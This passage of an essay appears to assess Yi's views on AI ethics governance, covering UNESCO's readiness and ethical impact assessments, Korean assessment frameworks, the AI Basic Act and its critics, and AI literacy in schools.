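In the guide, Yi argued for starting with self-regulation by AI developers and users. He reasoned that the technology and its effects were still uncertain, and that ethics works only when people follow a rule because they accept it and would do so without fear of punishment.

Uncertainty is a good reason to avoid detailed law. A legislator who specifies permitted techniques may find that engineers have abandoned them before the law takes effect, and a mistaken ban can be hard to repeal. But David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, pointed out in 1980 that a technology is easiest to change early, when people know least about its effects, and that by the time they know more, industries and habits depend on it. Yi's reason accounts for the early lack of knowledge but not for the later difficulty of change. On environmental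 protection, the governments took the opposite view of uncertainty. The adopted text has them favour precaution where nobody can show that an AI application works as intended or has adequate safeguards. Researchers had also documented some problems by 2021, such as bias in automated hiring and face recognition, and legislators can prohibit discrimination without predicting the next technique.

Yi supports his claim about internalisation by comparing how the United States and Europe handle research misconduct. The American government defines misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, and can bar offenders from public funding. European countries have traditionally relied more on universities and on codes written by researchers. It is plausible that scientists who helped to write a code take it more seriously, and that people facing only penalties learn to stay just inside the rules.

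However, the comparison would support Yi only if the European approach led to better conduct, and reliable figures for comparing the two are lacking. Europe has also moved towards outside control. In 2015 the Karolinska Institute in Stockholm cleared its surgeon Paolo Macchiarini of misconduct in his work on artificial windpipes, then found him guilty in 2018. Sweden has since transferred such investigations from universities to a national board set up by law.

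Yi's own contrast between faking data and weighing conflicting values raises a further difficulty. Scientists can internalise the rule against fabrication because they agree on it, but an AI company that has fully internalised its own view of privacy may still impose a bad compromise on its users. Companies also compete, so one that restrains itself can lose customers to one that doesn't. A law can protect the more careful company by binding both.

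Yi is probably right that punishment alone produces grudging compliance, but "only when people internalise it" is too strong. Drink-driving laws worked first through fear of the police and later helped make the practice shameful, so a legal rule can come before the attitude that sustains it. Some useful rules need no change of attitude. For example, an outside auditor can inspect a hiring system whether or not its maker cares about fairness.

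Starting with self-regulation still allows states to legislate later, and adaptive governance makes sense only if they are prepared to do so. In the adopted text, the governments asked for regular reviews of laws and policies but set no test for deciding that voluntary measures have failed. The text uses neither "self-regulation" nor "hard governance", the terms that marked the two ends of the range in May 2020.

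## Carrying out the Recommendation in Korea and abroad

The Recommendation lets states choose their own measures, so its effect in South Korea depends on the country's aims for AI. Yi describes two aims that are hard to combine. In 2020 he told the Rathenau Instituut that Korea was economically developed and strong in memory chips but still outside the top group in AI, "somewhere between developed and under-developed countries".

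Many Koreans resent American platforms such as Facebook and Google for collecting users' data without sharing any of the benefits, which gives Korea some sympathy with African states that demand data sovereignty. But Korean AI start-ups were expanding into Southeast Asia, Europe and South America, and Naver, the largest Korean search company, also gathers data abroad, so rules strict enough to restrain Google could restrain Korean companies too.

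Yi believes that this middle position allows Korea to broker agreements between rich and poor states. It gives Korean diplomats a reason to take both sides seriously, but a broker also needs both sides' trust. In 2024, after a leak of users' data, Japan's government told the company that runs the messaging app Line to review its capital ties with Naver, where the app originated. Korean politicians protested, defending a Korean company against a foreign state's control over data, although Yi had described Korea as sympathetic to such control. Korea has also become more ambitious. Its government wanted to be among the top four in AI in 2020, and by May 2024 it was aiming for the top three. As Korea approaches that goal, it has less in common with the states that mainly supply data.

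### Consultation after top-down policy

Yi told the Rathenau Instituut that Korean governments had for years dealt with social issues from the top down. Officials followed what he called the information deficit model, which assumes that people object to a policy because they lack the experts' knowledge and will accept it once the experts vouch for it. After the democratic uprisings of the 1980s and 1990s, he said, Korea developed a strong tradition of public engagement. A national nanotechnology initiative in 2002 prompted the law on technology assessment, which followed in 2003. Since 2015, KISTEP has increasingly involved ordinary citizens in the assessments.

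Yi's example of what happens without consultation is the 2008 protests, which he admitted had nothing to do with the effects of technology. The government wanted to resume imports of American beef, which it had halted in 2003 because of mad-cow disease. Up to a million people gathered in central Seoul, and the imports resumed only under restrictions. Yi concluded that officials don't always enjoy consulting the public but know that leaving people out can backfire.

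That is a reason to avoid protests, and officials can act on it without wanting to learn anything from the public. A government that consults for this reason may do so after making the main decisions. Yi's account of the project on teenage delinquency, for example, gives no indication that anyone consulted the teenagers.

### UNESCO's two assessments

UNESCO offers governments two tools for putting the Recommendation into practice. It launched both in Prague in December 2022 and published the detailed methods in 2023.

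The readiness assessment examines a whole country. Yi goes through its questionnaire in the 2024 brief. It opens with five general questions, such as which ministry is responsible for AI and whether the government tells citizens when it uses automated systems to make decisions about them. Then come 30 indicators:

- eight on law, including data protection and freedom of information;
- five on society and culture, including public trust and the environment;
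- ten on science and education, from research spending to what schools teach;
- three on the economy;
- four on technical infrastructure, including computing capacity.

Yi suggests that the economic indicators cover the economy in general because a country needs public money to build institutions for AI ethics. One of the opening questions is whether the government has identified areas that would benefit from its intervention. Yi takes this to mean that UNESCO expects ethics policy to help a country's AI industry as well as restrain it. He connects the question with the hope of many poorer states that AI will let them catch up quickly with richer ones.

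UNESCO staff carry out the assessment as a team with the country's national commission for UNESCO and representatives of the state, universities and companies. UNESCO and the country divide the work. They produce a report on what the country lacks and how to provide it, which Yi compares to consultancy. The *Cambodia AI Readiness Assessment (RAM) Report 2025* (2026), for example, notes that the country has no finished national AI strategy.

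The ethical impact assessment examines a single AI system. According to UNESCO's *Ethical Impact Assessment* (2023), its purpose is to "identify and assess benefits, concerns and risks of AI systems", as well as ways to prevent or repair harm. The people responsible for the system first answer questions about its scope, who is responsible for what, and whom they have consulted. They then work through most of the Recommendation's ten principles, from safety to public awareness.

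Yi thinks the best time for an assessment is the design stage, when changes are easiest, but it can also catch harm from a system already in use. He notes that UNESCO objects to companies releasing generative AI to the public as an experiment without such an assessment. He expects this tool to help states more directly than the readiness assessment, since a government can't correct the effects of an AI system before it knows what they are.

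### Why Yi thought Korea could skip the readiness assessment

Yi reported that by August 2024 only Brazil, Chile, Morocco and Senegal had finished the readiness assessment. Another 51 countries were still working on it: 18 in Africa, 12 in Latin America, ten in Asia and the Pacific, eight in Europe and North America, and three in the Arab region. The Netherlands was the only technologically advanced country he found among the 55, and he didn't count it as a leader in AI. The United States, China, Canada, the United Kingdom, France, Japan, Singapore and Korea had not taken part.

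He explained that such countries already had their own strategies for developing and governing AI. They might consider an assessment unnecessary or, more realistically, a nuisance, because its conclusions could conflict with those strategies. Korea aimed to become a top-three AI power and planned to establish a national AI committee within the year to coordinate research, industry, ethics and safety. Yi therefore saw no pressing reason for Korea to take part.

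This explains why a government would avoid the assessment, but it is weaker evidence that the country has nothing to gain from it. A government may need to know about a conflict with its national strategy. Yi partly concedes this later in the brief, where he suggests that Korea could use UNESCO's method and a similar one from the World Bank to find its own gaps. Korea would then get some of the benefit, but its officials would be judging their own work.

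Yi expected the committee to provide coordination, but that work was still unfinished two years later. Cho Byeo-ri (2026), in *하정우 부위원장 “AI기본법 중심으로 부처별 입법 일관성 강화”*, reports that in November 2026 the vice-chair of the national AI strategy committee promised common guidelines to help ministries write consistent AI-related laws. An assessment in 2024 might have identified the same problem, since it covers who is responsible for governing AI.

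More countries have since published reports, including Bangladesh (UNDP's *BANGLADESH Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report*, 2025). India is the most interesting case for Yi's explanation. UNESCO and India's information technology ministry launched the Indian report on 16 February 2026 at an international AI summit in New Delhi (UNESCO, 2026). The assessors consulted more than 600 people and organisations, according to Digital Watch's *AI Readiness Assessment Report highlights India’s progress and gaps in ethical AI*. India has a large technology industry and a national AI programme, which was a partner in the assessment. A country with a national strategy can therefore still accept an outside review, though India wasn't on Yi's list of AI leaders. It is unclear whether Korea has taken part since 2024.

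### Three Korean assessments

Yi argued that Korea was already carrying out the Recommendation in its own way. The government had begun work on AI ethics in 2020, at about the same time as UNESCO. After setting out its principles, it introduced checklists for companies and a certification scheme for trustworthy AI. Yi considered Korea relatively exemplary by any standard and pointed to three kinds of assessment.

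The ethical impact framework closest to UNESCO's comes from the Korea Information Society Development Institute (KISDI), a state research institute working for the science ministry. KISDI published a draft in November 2023 and a final version in 2024. The government selects a type of AI product or service, and analysts study how it works and who uses it. They assess it against the ten requirements of Korea's 2020 ethics standards, list its positive and negative effects, and then advise on policy. Yi expected a trial on a particular service before the end of 2024.

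KISTEP's technology assessment is broader, because the law requires assessors to consider economic, social, legal, environmental and gender effects as well as ethical ones. The topic for 2024 was trustworthy and safe AI. KISTEP planned to combine experts' analysis with discussion among citizens, and it chose applications such as medical AI and humanoid robots to give the citizens something concrete to discuss.

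The National Information Society Agency (NIA) studies the social impact of digital services under another law. In 2023 it ran a trial study of AI in health care and finance, using surveys and interviews with experts and the companies providing the services. It planned to study education and transport in 2024 and to include the general public. Including the public matters because a bank's staff may not know how its lending software affects people who never complain.

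Yi described plans and early trials, which are good evidence that Korea had started to build institutions for AI ethics but don't show that anyone changed an AI service because of an assessment. He also counted KISTEP's study towards Korea's record on the Recommendation, although the law would have required an assessment that year even without UNESCO.

### Positive, negative and neither

Yi's more basic criticism of studies like these is that they sort a technology's effects into positive and negative. He gives the example of the decline of book reading. An assessor would probably list it as a harm of digital media, but whether it is harmful depends on what people do instead and what they valued in books. Someone who gives up novels and learns to repair engines from online videos has both lost and gained something.

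The criticism follows from Yi's view that AI ethics requires weighing conflicting values. If an assessor settles such a conflict by listing a change only as a benefit or only as a risk, readers may not notice that the assessor made a choice. Both KISDI's framework and UNESCO's own distinction between benefits and risks are open to this objection.

Some effects can still be classed simply as harms or benefits. If a bank's software confuses two applicants and refuses the wrong one a loan, people can call that a harm without debating values. For changes like the decline of reading, an assessor could record who gains, who loses and by what standard. Citizens' panels could then debate that record, though ministers would find it a less convenient summary.

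In the 2024 brief, Yi also wrote that an assessment should act as a "helper" (도우미), showing companies where they fall short and how to improve, rather than end in a score. He thought the results mattered less than feeding them back, so that companies became better at handling ethical problems and citizens understood AI better. Companies would also be better prepared for stricter rules abroad.

A company can aim for a high score and ignore whatever the score leaves out, so Yi's worry about optimisation applies here too. But a hospital choosing between two diagnostic systems can't do much with private advice to their makers, and advice may have little effect on a company that doesn't want to improve. Assessors could publish their main findings and still help the company fix the problems they found. KISDI's framework would need some adjustment for either purpose, because a report on a whole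 group of services doesn't show what any one company has done wrong.

### Yi's advice on regulation in 2024

In the guide, Yi had wanted to start with self-regulation, but by 2024 he put more weight on law. Until 2023, he wrote, the European Union was preparing to regulate AI while the United States emphasised innovation, and there seemed little room for agreement. After seeing ChatGPT and similar systems, the leading AI countries decided that it was too dangerous to leave regulation of the largest generative models to companies alone. President Joe Biden issued an executive order on AI in 2023, and the European Parliament passed the AI Act, with heavy penalties, in 2024. Yi concluded that some degree of regulation was now a given.

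Yi also discussed the large American and Korean companies that joined governments at the AI summits in Britain in 2023 and Seoul in 2024, which produced only general, non-binding statements. He suggested that the largest companies might welcome costly rules because smaller rivals couldn't afford to comply, a strategy he called kicking away the ladder. Even without that strategy, a company that expects regulation has good reason to join the talks early and push for rules it can accept. Yi presented this explanation as probable and gave no direct evidence of the companies' motives. Some executives may also have been worried about what their systems could do.

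Yi advised Korea to build the core of the emerging international rules into its own law and to be careful about adding burdens found nowhere else. Korean companies have to sell abroad, so they gain from learning rules that apply in many markets, while a purely Korean requirement raises their costs without preparing them for foreign markets. He wanted the AI bill then before parliament to draw on UNESCO's ethical impact assessment and the World Bank's readiness assessment.

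AI regulation has lasted, as Yi expected, but a common core for Korean legislators to follow has been harder to find. President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and in July 2026 the European Union postponed its main duties for high-risk AI until at least December 2027. Meanwhile, other rules have multiplied. In *한국, 미국·중국보다 AI 규제 안해…안전 고민하는 컨트롤타워 세워야*, an interview by Park Sang-hyuk (2026), Jeon Chang-bae, head of a Korean non-profit for AI ethics, mentioned American state laws that protect children from harmful chatbot content and China's compulsory labels for deepfakes.

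### The AI Basic Act

Parliament passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, more than four months after Yi's brief. It took effect on 22 January 2026. The Act can therefore be compared with Yi's advice, but that advice is not his assessment of the Act.

According to the law firm Shin & Kim's *AI 기본법 시행과 그 시사점* (2026), the Act covers companies that develop generative, very powerful or "high-impact" AI or use it in their products. High-impact AI can seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights in fields such as medicine, hiring and lending. Companies must tell users when a product relies on generative or high-impact AI and label what generative AI produces. Those offering high-impact AI must also manage its risks and keep it under human supervision, and developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce the risks those models pose.

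The Act includes a weak form of the impact assessment Yi wanted. It calls for providers of high-impact AI to make an effort to assess its effects on basic rights beforehand, so a company that tries but does little has arguably complied. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly 20,000 dollars, compared with up to 35 million euros or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover in the European Union. The science ministry also announced a grace period of at least a year before it would impose fines.

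Many Korean critics consider this too little. Lee (2025) reports in *S. Korea* that when the ministry published its draft decree for applying the Act, civil society groups described the regulation as "virtually non-existent". Jeon told Park that the penalties were too light. In a law review article, Kim (2026) found that the Act's criteria for what it regulates are abstract, its duties don't bind companies, and its enforcement powers are too weak. Yang Seung-yeop (2025), in *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계*, described the Act as a mixture of the European and American approaches that leans towards promoting industry, and objected that it contains nothing on the use of AI in social security.

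Other critics find the Act too strict. *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025), by the American think tank ITIF, praises the Act's support for industry but criticises definitions broad enough to cover ordinary tools, and the use of paperwork instead of checks on how well systems perform. In *AI 기본법에 따른 혁신과 규제 사이의 방향*, a report for a Korean free-market institute, Jeon Soo-bong (2025) warns that the vague category of high-impact AI could be applied very widely, though companies also welcomed having a legal standard at all.

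Both camps complain that the Act is vague. Neither a company nor a person harmed by its product can tell whether the Act covers that product. More precise criteria would help both, whatever the level of the fines.

The Act does fairly well on content by Yi's test, since European law also includes duties to label AI output and control high-risk uses. Timing is a bigger problem. Korea put its duties for high-impact AI into force before Europe applied the equivalent ones, so Korean companies face requirements at home that they don't yet face in Europe. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) notes that the Act also applies outside Korea, so foreign companies can't avoid it simply by operating from abroad. That makes competition within Korea fairer. But a small Korean company with most of its customers at home will feel the costs more than a global one, which was part of Yi's worry about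 the ladder.

Legislators are already revising the Act. Ahn Se-jun (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, counted nine amending bills between 22 June and 3 August 2026. One would let the state designate and control AI models that threaten national security, and another would count software that assigns work to employees as high-impact AI. A third would drop the labelling requirement where AI has only helped with simple editing, such as correcting colours. Such frequent revision is close to the adaptive governance that the UNESCO drafters agreed on, but it also makes it harder for companies to plan.

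In August 2026 the government adopted new ethics principles under the Act, updating the 2020 guidelines to cover AI agents and robots, according to MLex's *South Korea unveils final draft of national AI ethics principles* (2026). Experts quoted in The Korea Times' *Korea's AI ethics principles lack binding force, specificity* (2026) said the principles resembled a broad declaration of values and lacked standards for applying them. Two years earlier, Yi had urged the government to move beyond principles and assessment tools and help people act on them. The government has promised worked examples and checklists for particular industries, which would be closer to what he wanted.

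### Teaching the limits of AI

The 2024 brief ends with a discussion of education. Yi wrote that Korean schools were quick to adopt new technology and were trying hard to bring generative AI into teaching. He agreed that future workers would need to use AI well, but argued that using it in education makes sense only if pupils also learn its limits and how to examine its output critically. He called for a national plan based on a broader idea of AI literacy and on reflection about what future is desirable.

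Korea's experience with AI textbooks soon gave his warning some support. The government introduced these digital textbooks, which adapt exercises to each pupil, in March 2025. After much criticism from teachers and parents, parliament removed their status as official textbooks that August. Haste and cost also contributed to the textbooks' troubles, so the case doesn't prove that lessons on the limits of AI would have prevented them.

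UNESCO and the Korean company LG have since developed a course for adults. LG (2024) announced it during the Seoul summit, and it is now free on Coursera. Radar Tecnológico's *UNESCO launches free global AI ethics MOOC* describes it as practical guidance for students, professionals and policymakers, which matches Yi's view that officials need such training too. LG also sells AI, so outside teachers should check whether the course accurately presents the weaknesses of commercial systems.

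Cheating in exams shows that teaching pupils about AI's errors is not enough. Jeon told Park that the authorities had warnings of AI cheating in earlier exams, including with smart glasses, but produced countermeasures only a week before the national university entrance exam of November 2026. Students who cheat this way rely on AI to be right, and it often will be. Teachers therefore also need to explain what pupils lose when AI answers correctly for them. Pupils who have never worked through such problems themselves will find it hard to examine an answer critically, which is the ability Yi most wants schools to teach.
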